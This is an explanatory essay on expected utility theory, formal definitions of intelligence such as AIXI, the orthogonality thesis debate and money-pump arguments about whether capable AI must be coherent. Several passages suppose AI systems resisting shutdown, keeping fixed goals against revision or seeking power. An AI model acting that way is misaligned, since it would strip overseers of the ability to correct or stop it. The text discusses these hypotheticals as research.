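# The rational-agent model as a foundation for artificial general intelligence, and how well it fits human choice

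## Preferences, utility and the rational agent

The rational-agent model is a mathematical account of how an agent chooses when the outcome is uncertain. An agent is anything that chooses between options, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. The model assigns every possible outcome a number, called its utility, and the rational agent picks the option with the highest utility on average. Economists apply the model to insurance, investment and bargaining, and philosophers treat it as a standard of sensible choice. Researchers in artificial intelligence adopted it to describe how an intelligent machine behaves. Several well-known arguments about the risks of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) start from this model.

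Moscati, in *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility*, traces the idea to the seventeenth century, when the mathematician Christiaan Huygens valued a gamble at its average payoff. If one hand hides three shillings and the other seven, the right to pick a hand is worth five. In 1728 Gabriel Cramer described a coin game for which this rule fails. The player receives one écu (a French coin) if tails first comes up on the first throw, two if on the second, four if on the third, and so on. Each possible throw adds half an écu to the average payoff, and the number of throws has no limit, so the average is infinite. By Huygens's rule the player ought to pay any price to play, but no sensible person would. Cramer argued that people value money by the use they can make of it, and he suggested measuring that value by the square root of the amount. On this assumption the game is worth about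 2.9 écus. Daniel Bernoulli published the first full version of the theory in 1738.

### Preferences and lotteries

Cramer and Bernoulli began with the value of money to a person and worked out what the person should choose. The modern theory starts with preferences and derives numbers from them. A preference is a comparison between two options. A ≽ B means that the agent finds A at least as good as B. If A ≽ B and B ≽ A, the agent is indifferent, written A ~ B. If A ≽ B but not B ≽ A, the agent strictly prefers A, written A ≻ B.

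There is a long dispute over what a preference is. Many economists work with revealed preference, which they infer from what an agent chooses, not from what it says. Most philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), think of a preference as a judgement that explains the choice. The two readings differ on whether an agent can compare every pair of options. An agent that must choose between two options will always take one, so on the economists' reading it ranks every pair. On the philosophers' reading, someone might have no view on whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to reach the age of sixty.

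If an agent can rank a finite set of options from best to worst, with ties allowed, we can assign numbers to the options so that better ones get higher numbers. These numbers are a utility function, but only their order matters, so 3, 2, 1 serve as well as 100, 2, 1. This is enough for choosing between outcomes that are certain, but not for risky choices, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* shows. A walker faces a 60% chance of rain. She would most like to be dry with her hands free, then dry with an umbrella, then wet. With utilities of 10, 5 and 0, taking the umbrella averages 5 and leaving it averages 4. With utilities of 8, 4 and 2, which keep the same order, taking it averages 4 and leaving it averages 4.4. To advise the walker, we need to know how much worse it is to be wet, and her ranking does not include that information.

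Lotteries supply it. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes, each with a stated probability, and pA + (1−p)B stands for the lottery that yields A with probability p and B otherwise. A certain outcome counts as a lottery with a probability of 1. The prizes of a lottery may themselves be lotteries, in which case the agent multiplies the probabilities through and looks only at the final chances. The expected utility of a lottery L is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

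EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

### The four axioms

The standard argument that an agent should rank lotteries by this sum derives the sum from four conditions on preferences, none of which involves utility.

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries. For all L and M, L ≽ M or M ≽ L, or both.
- Transitivity: the agent's preferences do not run in a circle. If L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
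- Continuity: some mixture of a better and a worse lottery is exactly as good as one that lies between them. If L ≽ M ≽ N, there is a probability p for which pL + (1−p)N ~ M.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them as it was. For every N and every p above 0, L ≽ M if and only if pL + (1−p)N ≽ pM + (1−p)N.

The usual defence of transitivity is that an agent without it is open to a money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with something it likes less than what it could have kept. Continuity rules out outcomes so bad that even the smallest chance of them is never worth taking. Many people feel that death is such an outcome and that they would never risk it for $10. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped.

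Independence needs more explanation. Suppose a coin toss gives you a bicycle on tails, and on heads gives you either a radio or a mug, whichever you chose in advance. The bicycle is the same either way, and you never get it together with the radio or the mug, so it seems to have no bearing on which of the two you should choose. This intuition is persuasive in the abstract, but people often choose against it in experiments.

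### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

The theorem comes from *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), by the mathematician von Neumann and the economist Morgenstern. They argued for it mostly in words in the first edition and added the axiomatic derivation as an appendix to the second. They proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that L ≽ M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M). This is a representation theorem, meaning a proof that choices satisfy certain axioms if and only if they can be described as maximising some function. Because the theorem holds in both directions, a single genuine violation of an axiom means that no utility function fits the agent's preferences, at least while the outcomes are described in the same way.

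An example illustrates most of the proof. Ines may win a bicycle, a radio or a mug, and she prefers them in that order. We assign utilities u(bicycle) = 1 and u(mug) = 0. She can then choose between the radio for certain and a gamble that yields the bicycle with probability p and the mug otherwise. At p = 0.95 she takes the gamble, and at p = 0.3 she keeps the radio. By continuity, she is indifferent at some value of p between these. If that value is 0.7, the utility of the radio is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

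With those three numbers one can work out her choice between two lotteries she has never seen.

| | Bicycle | Radio | Mug | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery L | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 + 0.14 = 0.64 |
| Lottery M | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 + 0.56 = 0.66 |

Ines should narrowly prefer M. Independence lets us replace the radio in each lottery with the gamble she likes exactly as much. Both lotteries then offer only the bicycle or the mug, with a 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.64 chance of the bicycle in L and a 0.66 chance in M. She prefers the better chance of the bicycle, so she should take M. The general proof works the same way for any finite number of outcomes. It replaces each outcome with an equivalent gamble on the best and the worst, then compares the chances of the best. If Ines had been indifferent at 0.6 instead of 0.7, the chances would have been 0.62 for L and 0.58 for M, and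 she should have taken L.

The 0.7 describes which gambles Ines would accept, so it partly reflects her attitude to risk. It does not mean that a radio would give her 70% of the pleasure of a bicycle. Suppose she were also indifferent between $500 for certain and a gamble with a 0.7 chance of $1,000 and a 0.3 chance of nothing. She would then be treating $500 in hand as equal to a gamble that pays $700 on average.

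The choice of 1 and 0 for the ends of Ines's scale was also arbitrary. If we multiply every utility by 50 and add 10, the bicycle scores 60, the radio 45 and the mug 10. L now comes to 42 and M to 43, so M still wins. We can use any positive multiplier and add any constant, much as we can give a temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. No other changes are consistent with her choices. An outcome therefore has utility only relative to other outcomes. We also cannot conclude that Ines and her neighbour want the radio equally because both give it 0.7, since the neighbour may want the bicycle more than anything while Ines merely thinks it the best of a dull set of prizes.

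The axioms also do not specify what an agent wants. Agents that want to hoard money, help others or collect bottle tops can all be coherent, meaning that their preferences satisfy the four axioms.

### Savage and probabilities from choices

Ines knew the odds, but often nobody does. In Moscati's example, someone who buys a ticket in a 10,000-ticket lottery can work out the chances, while a patient facing surgery has only a degree of belief that it will go well. The statistician Leonard Savage extended the theory to cases like the surgery in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He replaced lotteries with acts, which assign an outcome to each possible state of the world. For example, going out without an umbrella assigns a miserable walk to rain and a pleasant one to dry weather. Savage used a longer list of axioms for preferences between acts. It included the sure-thing principle, a close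 relative of independence, under which an agent comparing two acts ignores any states where they have the same outcome. From these axioms he derived both a utility function and a probability for every event, such that the agent ranks acts by expected utility. As before, the agent's choices leave the scale and zero point of the utilities open, but they fix the probabilities completely.

An agent's choices between bets can reveal the exact probability she assigns to an event. If she would rather win a prize if it rains than win the same prize if a coin lands heads, she thinks rain is more likely than heads. Three tosses of the coin have eight possible sequences, and if she does not mind which one carries the prize, she is treating each as having a probability of 1/8. If she would rather bet on rain than on any three of the sequences, but would rather bet on any four than on rain, her probability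 of rain lies between 3/8 and 4/8. Ten tosses have 1,024 possible sequences, so the same method can narrow her probability to within a thousandth.

Savage's result requires the agent to have preferences over all possible acts, where an act is any assignment of outcomes to states. Some of these acts are impossible to perform, such as one that leads to a miserable wet walk whether or not it rains.

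### Acting "as if"

Neither proof describes what goes on inside the agent. In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) gives the usual statement of the von Neumann–Morgenstern result, that an agent satisfying the axioms behaves as if it were maximising the expectation of a utility function. Suppose a program holds only a long list of pairs of lotteries, with one lottery in each pair ticked, and neither stores utilities nor calculates expected ones. If some utility function fits all the ticks, the program acts as if it maximised expected utility, and an observer could use that function to predict its choices. On this reading, saying that Ines took M *because* M had the higher expected utility explains nothing, since the utilities summarise her preferences.

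Moscati finds no consensus on the separate question of whether people have something in their heads that corresponds to the function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* concede that Savage's probabilities and utilities might be quite disconnected from the agent's real beliefs and desires, and that some other formula might match her psychology better. They still favour the literal reading, arguing that real beliefs and desires best explain so orderly a pattern of choice. That argument depends on how closely the agent's choices fit the axioms. A literal reading also faces a practical obstacle. Levine notes that the classical picture assumes unlimited computation, because an agent that really did the calculations would have to update its probabilities exactly and search an exponentially large number of possible courses of events.

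### Describing, prescribing and designing

Stefánsson observes in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk* that economists use the model to explain, predict and prescribe choices. Evidence against one use may not count against another. The model is wrong as a description if people don't choose as it predicts, but their choices don't refute it as a claim about how they ought to choose. For example, someone may agree that buying a lottery ticket is foolish and still buy one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that the theory makes faulty predictions in many real situations, but that this does not settle whether people should follow it.

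Engineers also use the model as a plan for building something that chooses. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* bases artificial agents on utility theory, even though it accepts that prospect theory predicts human decisions better. Prospect theory, which the textbook presents in its section *Prospect Theory*, is a psychological theory on which people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to their current position. The textbook's reasoning is that what best matches human choice need not be best for a machine. A designed system can literally calculate with a utility function, rather than only behave as if it had one, because a programmer can write the function down. Levine points to a looser version in reinforcement learning, where developers train a system to increase a numerical score, its reward function. The score is explicit, but increasing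 it often does not become the trained system's own goal.

### Choice with noise

Everything so far assumes an agent that picks the better option every time. Real choosers waver, and someone who faces the same pair twice may answer differently. Researchers who want to estimate utilities from such data need a rule that connects utility to the frequency of a choice. The commonest is the logit choice rule, in which exp is the exponential function:

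P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B))))

When the two utilities are equal, the agent chooses each option half the time. When A's utility is higher by 1, it chooses A about 73% of the time; by 2, about 88%; by 3, about 95%. Differences in utility can also be calculated from choice frequencies, because the difference equals the natural logarithm of the odds. This makes the rule testable. If an agent picks A over B three times in four, and B over C three times in four, the odds are 3 to 1 in each case. The odds of A over C should then be 9 to 1, so the agent should pick A 90% of the time.

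Under this rule the scale of the utilities is no longer arbitrary. On the scale from 10 to 60, Ines's lottery M has an expected utility of 43 and L has 42, so she would choose M 73% of the time. On the scale from 0 to 1 the gap is 0.02, and she would choose M only 50.5% of the time. Adding a constant still makes no difference, but the multiplier now measures how reliably she acts on her preferences, and a researcher has to estimate it from her choices.

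Noise also makes it harder to tell when an agent is incoherent. Suppose three options, A, B and C, have the same utility, and an agent that follows the logit rule chooses once from each of the three pairs. The eight possible patterns of choices are equally likely, and two of them are cycles (A over B, B over C and C over A, or the reverse). The agent will therefore appear to violate transitivity a quarter of the time, even though its utilities are consistent.

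## How intelligence came to be defined as maximising utility

The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms concern consistency and do not mention intelligence. An agent can satisfy all four and still misjudge the odds so badly that it rarely gets what it prefers. AI researchers added a definition of intelligence as the extent to which an agent can achieve its goals. They have worded this definition in many ways, only some of which involve a utility function.

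### The standard model

Most AI students meet the definition in *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. It counts anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them as an agent, even a thermostat. According to *(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023), the textbook sorts the possible aims of AI by whether a system should imitate humans or meet a standard of rationality, and by whether it should do so in its reasoning or its behaviour. Behaving rationally means acting to achieve the best expected outcome, and correct reasoning is only one way to do that.

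Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, calls the resulting framework the standard model, in which people build a machine whose actions can be expected to achieve its objectives and then supply the objectives. He traces the idea to Aristotle, who held that we deliberate about means and take the end as given, and he credits von Neumann and Morgenstern with putting it into axioms. Some early AI researchers tried to emulate human thinking, but rationality became the dominant approach.

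In the standard model, the utility function, such as the cost function of a route planner, is an input. The axioms give a reason to think that a coherent designer has such a function, but they do not specify which one.

The model also does not specify how well a machine must perform. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi describe four standards that Russell distinguished. A perfectly rational agent maximises expected utility with every action, which is unrealistic in most environments. An agent with calculative rationality would eventually find the best action, but perhaps too late to use it. An agent with bounded rationality, an idea from the economist Herbert Simon, settles for the first option that is good enough. A boundedly optimal agent does as well as any agent could with the same computing resources. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi find no agreed definition of a rational agent in AI, although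 much of the debate still centres on perfect rationality.

### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who both later worked at Google DeepMind, tried to turn the definition into a measurement. They stated the definition informally in *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents* (2005). *Universal Intelligence* (2007) gives the full version, and its informal statement reads: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

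In their formal version, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. The reward takes the place of an instruction. Legg and Hutter wanted to be able to set an agent any goal without assuming that it understands language, much as a trainer sets a goal for a dog by handing out treats. They consider every environment that a computer could simulate, including ones with chance events, as long as the total reward can never exceed 1. The universal intelligence of an agent π is then

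Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all these environments μ, and V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect in μ.

K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. A long random string has high complexity, because the shortest program that prints it is almost always about as long as the string. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight in the sum.

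Some weighting is unavoidable, because nobody can give equal weight to infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter chose this one to reward the use of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. An intelligent person asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the four numbers, but it gives 58 next.

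A toy case with only two environments shows how the measure works. The environments are a button game with a complexity of 3 bits and a board game with a complexity of 5 bits, though real descriptions would be far longer. A specialist plays the board game perfectly but does badly at the button game, while a generalist does fairly well at both.

| | Weight | Specialist's expected reward | Generalist's expected reward |
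|---|---|---|---|
| Button game, K = 3 | 1/8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Board game, K = 5 | 1/32 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Υ | | 0.056 | 0.094 |

The two agents would tie if the games counted equally, but the measure gives more weight to the simpler game, so the generalist, which does better in it, scores much higher. Legg and Hutter make the same point about Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at world-champion level. It would score below a crude program that records which actions have brought reward and usually repeats the best one, because the crude program learns a little in almost every environment.

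The formula takes its utility function from the rewards that come with each environment, and does not assume that the agent has one of its own. An agent here is any rule that turns a history of observations into an action, whatever its internal workings, so even an agent with circular preferences would get a score. Under universal intelligence, coherence therefore matters only as far as it helps an agent earn those rewards.

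### AIXI and its limits

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI. Hutter defined it in 2000, and he and Legg later derived the measure from it. AIXI starts with the full set of environments, uses the weights 2^(−K(μ)) as its initial degrees of belief, and revises them after every observation. Before each action, it considers all possible futures, averages the rewards over the environments consistent with its observations so far, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

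If AIXI is playing one of the two games above and has one move left, the weights of 1/8 and 1/32 give odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 0.8, that it is the button game. Say it can choose between two moves, one earning 0.5 in the button game and nothing in the board game, the other earning nothing in the button game and 1 in the board game. Their expected rewards are 0.4 and 0.2, so AIXI chooses the first. If it had already seen something that the button game could never produce, it would be certain that it was playing the board game and would choose the second. This is textbook expected utility maximisation, with total reward as the utility. Hutter proved that AIXI converges to optimal performance wherever a general agent can.

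Nobody can build it, because no algorithm computes K. To be sure that a program is the shortest for a task, we would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those run for ever, and no general procedure can identify which. Even if we knew K, averaging over all futures would take an impractical amount of computation. For testing real agents, Legg and Hutter suggested generating environments at random and weighting the scores by program length. Legg and Veness (2011) worked on approximating the measure in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, and they note that it is computable only in the limit.

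Another objection is that the ranking depends on the reference machine, Legg and Hutter's term for the computer that runs the programs, because a program's length varies from one computer to another. A fixed translation program can convert between any two machines, so switching changes K by no more than a constant. In the toy case, though, a small change is enough to reverse the result. If a different machine has most of the board game built in, so that the board game takes 2 bits and the button game 6, the weights become 1/4 and 1/64, and the specialist now scores higher, by 0.253 to 0.159. Legg and Hutter concede that changing the machine can reorder agents. They expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple reference machines, but they had found no elegant solution.

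In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) object to any weighting of environments by simplicity. They know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler environments are more likely to be the true ones. They accept that simplicity matters when comparing how much computing algorithms need, and they point out that the case for Occam's razor in machine learning does not require the truth to be simple. In their account of decision theory, a chooser can safely discard an action if another does at least as well in every possible state and better in at least one. There is generally no uniquely best way to choose among the remaining actions.

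The same reasoning applies to ranking agents. If one agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in some, it ranks higher under any positive weights. If each does better than the other in some environments, as in the toy case, their order depends on the weights, which aren't determined by computation or logic. The formula makes "ability to achieve goals" precise only by stipulating those weights.

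AIXI also has a narrow kind of goal, since it maximises a reward signal from outside. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extended AIXI to a wide class of utility functions over the whole history of actions and observations. Partly for safety, they wanted a goal that a user could specify, because an agent that maximises external reward would arguably seek power whatever rewards its makers chose.

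Extending AIXI to general utility functions exposes a problem that was hidden when it used only rewards. Some of the programs in AIXI's set of hypotheses stop making predictions after a while, and the probabilities then add up to less than 1. One can interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. In an example from the paper, a safe action gives a reward of 1 per round, while a risky one has a one-in-two chance of ending everything and otherwise gives 2. If the reward in round t is multiplied by 2^(−t), always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3. This calculation works because a history that has ended brings no further reward. With a general utility function, the designer has to decide how good it is for the history to end at each point. Wyeth and Hutter also develop another interpretation, in which the missing probability represents ignorance,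 and they compute expected utility with a method designed for imprecise probabilities.

### From optimisation to goals

Steve Omohundro, the founder of Self-Aware Systems, took his definition of intelligence from microeconomics. He described "rational economic behavior" as the foundation of modern AI. Leaving aside limits on computing, he defined intelligence as choosing the action with the highest expected utility, given a model of the world and a utility function over everything the system will sense. He argued for having a utility function because other agents could exploit a system without one. He accepted that the full calculation is usually impractical, and expected real systems to come closer to this ideal as their computing resources grew.

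In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, defined intelligence in less economic terms, as efficient cross-domain optimisation, where optimising means steering the future towards some outcomes and away from others. A bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, but a human can watch both and build a dam with a honeycomb structure. Evolution also works across domains, but only by running millions of trials, so Yudkowsky wanted to divide the power to steer by the resources used. A follow-up post, *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, reviewed 71 definitions that Legg had compiled and dismissed the 53 from dictionaries and psychologists as "mere black boxes containing human parts".

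Legg and Hutter had rejected the division by resources. They wrote that a rat with human-level powers of learning and problem solving would not be more intelligent than a human merely because its brain was smaller. The two approaches are still close. *What is Intelligence?* (2013), published by MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, calls Legg and Hutter's idea "optimization power". Yudkowsky's definition contains no utility function. It needs a ranking of outcomes, because nobody can measure how well a system steers without knowing which outcomes count as better, but a ranking is a weaker requirement than a utility function for lotteries. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe intelligence as the work of predicting the world and steering it towards chosen outcomes. This definition also contains no utility function.

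In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) made the separation between intelligence and goals explicit. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means–ends reasoning, a sense that others call instrumental. His orthogonality thesis states that an agent's level of intelligence places almost no limit, in principle, on its final goals, meaning the goals it pursues for their own sake. For example, a highly intelligent AI could care only about counting grains of sand. The thesis concerns what is possible, and Bostrom adds that it does not imply that giving a machine the goal one wants would be easy.

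Bostrom avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers use it in a broader sense. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday, and who would choose agony on a Tuesday over slight pain on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom's argument requires only that such a man might still plan superbly. His definition doesn't include a utility function, and he allows that a superintelligent agent could lack full rationality, even of the instrumental kind, in some domains.

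Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), as quoted in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021), defines an entity as intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve what it wants, given what it has perceived. Nine pages later, Russell concludes that a rational agent maximises expected utility. He derives the utility function from an account of rational choice rather than including it in his definition of intelligence.

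The same book argues against building machines on the standard model, because people can seldom state their objectives completely and correctly. Russell proposes that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, which it should start out uncertain about and learn from human behaviour. The machine would still maximise expected utility, but the utility function would be people's, and the machine would not fully know it.

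### Definitions that need no utility function

Other definitions start from what humans can do. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) reports that artificial general intelligence commonly means AI that matches or exceeds human-level intelligence across different domains. Psychologists have long defined human intelligence by listing abilities. Legg and Hutter quote a statement signed by 52 experts that includes reasoning, planning, abstract thought and learning from experience. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues applied this approach to machines in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They use a well-educated adult as the standard for ten broad abilities, including mathematics, working memory and visual processing.

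Other definitions are based on learning. The psychologist Herbert Woodrow called intelligence "the capacity to acquire capacity". François Chollet, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), defines it as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, taking into account its built-in knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of the tasks. By Chollet's definition, a program that masters a game after millions of rounds may be less intelligent than a child who plays tolerably after ten.

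None of these definitions requires an agent to have preferences over outcomes. The examiner decides what counts as a correct answer on each test. A system could pass in all ten of Hendrycks's abilities and still make circular choices between lotteries, picking A over B, B over C and C over A. Legg and Hutter reply that abilities such as planning and reasoning allow an agent to achieve goals, so their own definition already includes them. Their argument is a plausible reason to expect these abilities in a successful agent, but not to expect a system with the abilities to have a goal of its own.

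*Bounded Alignment* (Minai, 2025) takes animals as its model and reaches an intermediate position. It defines general intelligence as an autonomous agent's ability to exploit its environment productively and creatively, on its own behalf, in almost any situation. Minai writes that a utility function is implicit in this definition, but that it may be arbitrarily complex and inaccessible even to the agent. Such a function would help little in forecasting the agent's behaviour, which Minai regards as open-ended and unknowable in advance.

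### Two senses of intelligence in one argument

The choice of definition matters most in arguments about risk. The essay *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* finds three conceptions of intelligence in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014): the ability to do most human cognitive tasks, a quantity on a single scale, and skill at means–ends reasoning. Müller and Cannon base a formal objection on a similar observation. They reconstruct the usual argument that AI could cause human extinction from two premises: that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that the orthogonality thesis is true.

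Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but in different senses of "intelligence". In the first premise, superintelligence means outperforming humans in virtually every domain, which is general intelligence. In the second, intelligence is skill at finding ways to achieve a given end. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion does not follow.

Müller and Cannon then test each sense of intelligence in both premises. They argue that general intelligence undermines the second premise, because humans sometimes reflect on their goals and revise them on ethical grounds, and a machine that surpasses humans at every kind of thinking should be able to do so too. They also think the first premise fails if intelligence is only instrumental. A Go program that only searches for good moves threatens nobody, however well it plays. It becomes dangerous when it can reason about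 things outside the game and work out, for example, that it cannot win if someone switches it off. But Müller and Cannon think only an arbitrary limit would then stop it from considering whether winning at Go is worth pursuing. They still accept that a highly capable instrumental system could do great damage if people designed or used it badly.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its final goal, but it would need a standard to judge that goal by, and the standard it has is the goal itself. If a machine that exists to make paperclips considers protecting ecosystems instead, it will compare the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to, and it will usually keep the goal it has.

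A paperclip maker would, however, rewrite its own goal if doing so led to more paperclips. For example, a stronger machine might threaten to destroy every paperclip unless the paperclip maker adopts a new goal, and promise to maintain 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) distinguishes a strong version of the thesis, in which almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal in any environment, from a weak version, in which this is possible in some environments. Such threats count against only the strong version.

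Häggström answers the charge that the line is arbitrary by distinguishing between being able to consider a thought and accepting it. Greater intelligence makes it harder to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because the claim is false. If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, it is also false that killing everyone has negative utility when the number of wins stays the same. If the claim were restated as a fact about suffering, the machine could accept it and carry on, because its goal doesn't involve suffering.

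He grants one way out, which is that there may be objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that knowing them compels it to act on them. He doubts that all three are true but does not rule it out. Even then, human survival would not be guaranteed, because the true morality might favour replacing people with something happier. He also reports Stuart Armstrong's suggestion that reflection might lead machines to one of a limited number of stable goals. Designers would then have to start a machine with goals close enough to a good stable goal.

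Häggström has the better case on the logic. The orthogonality thesis is that high intelligence and a strange goal can go together. Müller and Cannon need to show that intelligence forces agents to revise their goals, but the fact that some people do so shows only that it is possible. Their first premise also requires nothing beyond instrumental reasoning. Legg and Hutter's "wide range of environments" already provides the breadth that premise needs, since a machine can search as widely as it likes for ways to win at Go without ever questioning whether to win.

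Häggström's reply is weak where it relies on a fixed final goal. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why the paperclip maker could not discover a worthier goal and switch to it. Häggström answered that its goal would then have been, all along, to make paperclips until something worthier turned up. He later admits that this is somewhat circular. Such an answer fits any behaviour, because we can always describe a change of goal as obedience to a more complicated one. We therefore cannot use it to predict whether a given machine will keep its goal. The risk argument is valid for a machine that judges everything by one stable final goal, but defining intelligence as instrumental skill does not establish that a capable machine will do so.

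## Whether a capable agent must have a utility function

A well-known argument holds that a capable machine would end up with a utility function even if its designers did not give it one. Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, observed that an AI that had developed in some complicated way need not obey anybody's list of axioms. He thought it more convincing to show that breaking the axioms creates vulnerabilities, his term for anything that uses up an agent's resources with no benefit by its own standards. For example, someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco and Palo Alto to Berkeley will waste time and fuel driving in a circle. Omohundro stated as a theorem that an agent with no vulnerabilities must behave as a rational economic agent.

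Omohundro expected advanced AI to remove its own vulnerabilities. As a boy, he watched a bird attack its reflection in a car bumper every day for a month. Evolution would correct this behavior only if birds lived among shiny bumpers, because it works only on situations that occur. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) explains that markets have the same limit, since competitors put pressure only on the weaknesses they are currently exploiting. A machine that can inspect and rewrite itself could look for every possible weakness and remove it, if the repair did not take too many resources. The abstract of *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) applies this to sufficiently advanced AI "of any design".

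Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, made a similar case in terms of dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another available one does better by the agent's own standards. Put as premises, the shared argument is:

1. An agent that does not act as if it maximised expected utility is exploitable, meaning that its own preferences can lead it into a sure loss.
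2. Sufficiently advanced AI will not be exploitable.
3. Therefore sufficiently advanced AI will act as if it maximised expected utility.

### The classic money pump

The best evidence for premise 1 comes from circular preferences. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines an academic in 1955 with three possible contracts: A, a full professorship at $5,000; B, an associate professorship at $5,500; and C, an assistant professorship at $6,000. She prefers A to B and B to C because she would accept slightly lower pay for a more prestigious post. But she prefers C to A because the larger pay difference matters more to her than the prestige. She holds contract A, and a corrupt dean charges her $20 for each exchange.

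| Offer | She gives up | She receives | Why she accepts | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | She prefers C to A | $20 |
| 2 | C | B | She prefers B to C | $40 |
| 3 | B | A | She prefers A to B | $60 |

She has her original contract back and is $60 poorer, and the dean can start again.

This version works only on someone who considers each offer without looking ahead. If she knows all three offers in advance, and that the bargaining ends if she refuses one, she can reason backwards. At the third offer she would pay to exchange B for A, so accepting the second would leave her with A and $60 poorer. She would rather refuse the second offer and keep C, having spent only $20. At the first offer she is therefore choosing between keeping A and buying C for $20. She buys C and stops, having lost nothing by her own standards.

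Gustafsson answers by changing the order of the offers. The dean first demands $20 to leave contract A alone and end the meeting. If she refuses, he will offer to exchange A for B for free, and if she refuses that too, he will offer to exchange A for C. She knows she would accept C at the last step. Refusing B would therefore get her C, so she would take B. Her opening choice is then between A with $20 less and B, and she pays as long as $20 doesn't outweigh her preference for A. She could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers. If small sums never change her preferences, Gustafsson can lengthen the sequence until she pays more than $1,000,000.

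She might answer that an A she has paid for, when she could have had it free, is a different and worse outcome than an ordinary A. Gustafsson replies that if agents could distinguish outcomes however they liked, any sequence of choices would count as consistent. He treats two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other, and he argues that such a preference isn't rational in this case.

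### Risky choices and inconsistent beliefs

Circular preferences violate transitivity. Yudkowsky's example of violating independence is the Allais paradox, a pattern that experimenters have found in people. Many people would take $1 million for certain over a 90% chance of $5 million, but a 45% chance of $5 million over a 50% chance of $1 million. The second pair is the first with the chances halved, so independence requires the same choice in both.

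To exploit this pattern, Yudkowsky imagines a switch with two settings, one for the certain million and one for the 90% chance of five million. The switch starts on the million, and he will soon toss a coin. Heads pays nothing, and tails pays whatever the switch is set to. Before the toss, the player has a choice between a 50% chance of one million and a 45% chance of five million, and pays a penny to move the switch to five million. If the coin lands tails, the player faces the original choice and pays another penny to move the switch back, so it ends where it started and the player is two pennies poorer. A player who knew about both offers would foresee the second move and leave the switch alone, so this pump, like the dean's first one, works only on players who don't look ahead. Gustafsson argues that there are compelling pumps against agents who violate independence, transitivity or completeness,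 even if those agents look ahead.

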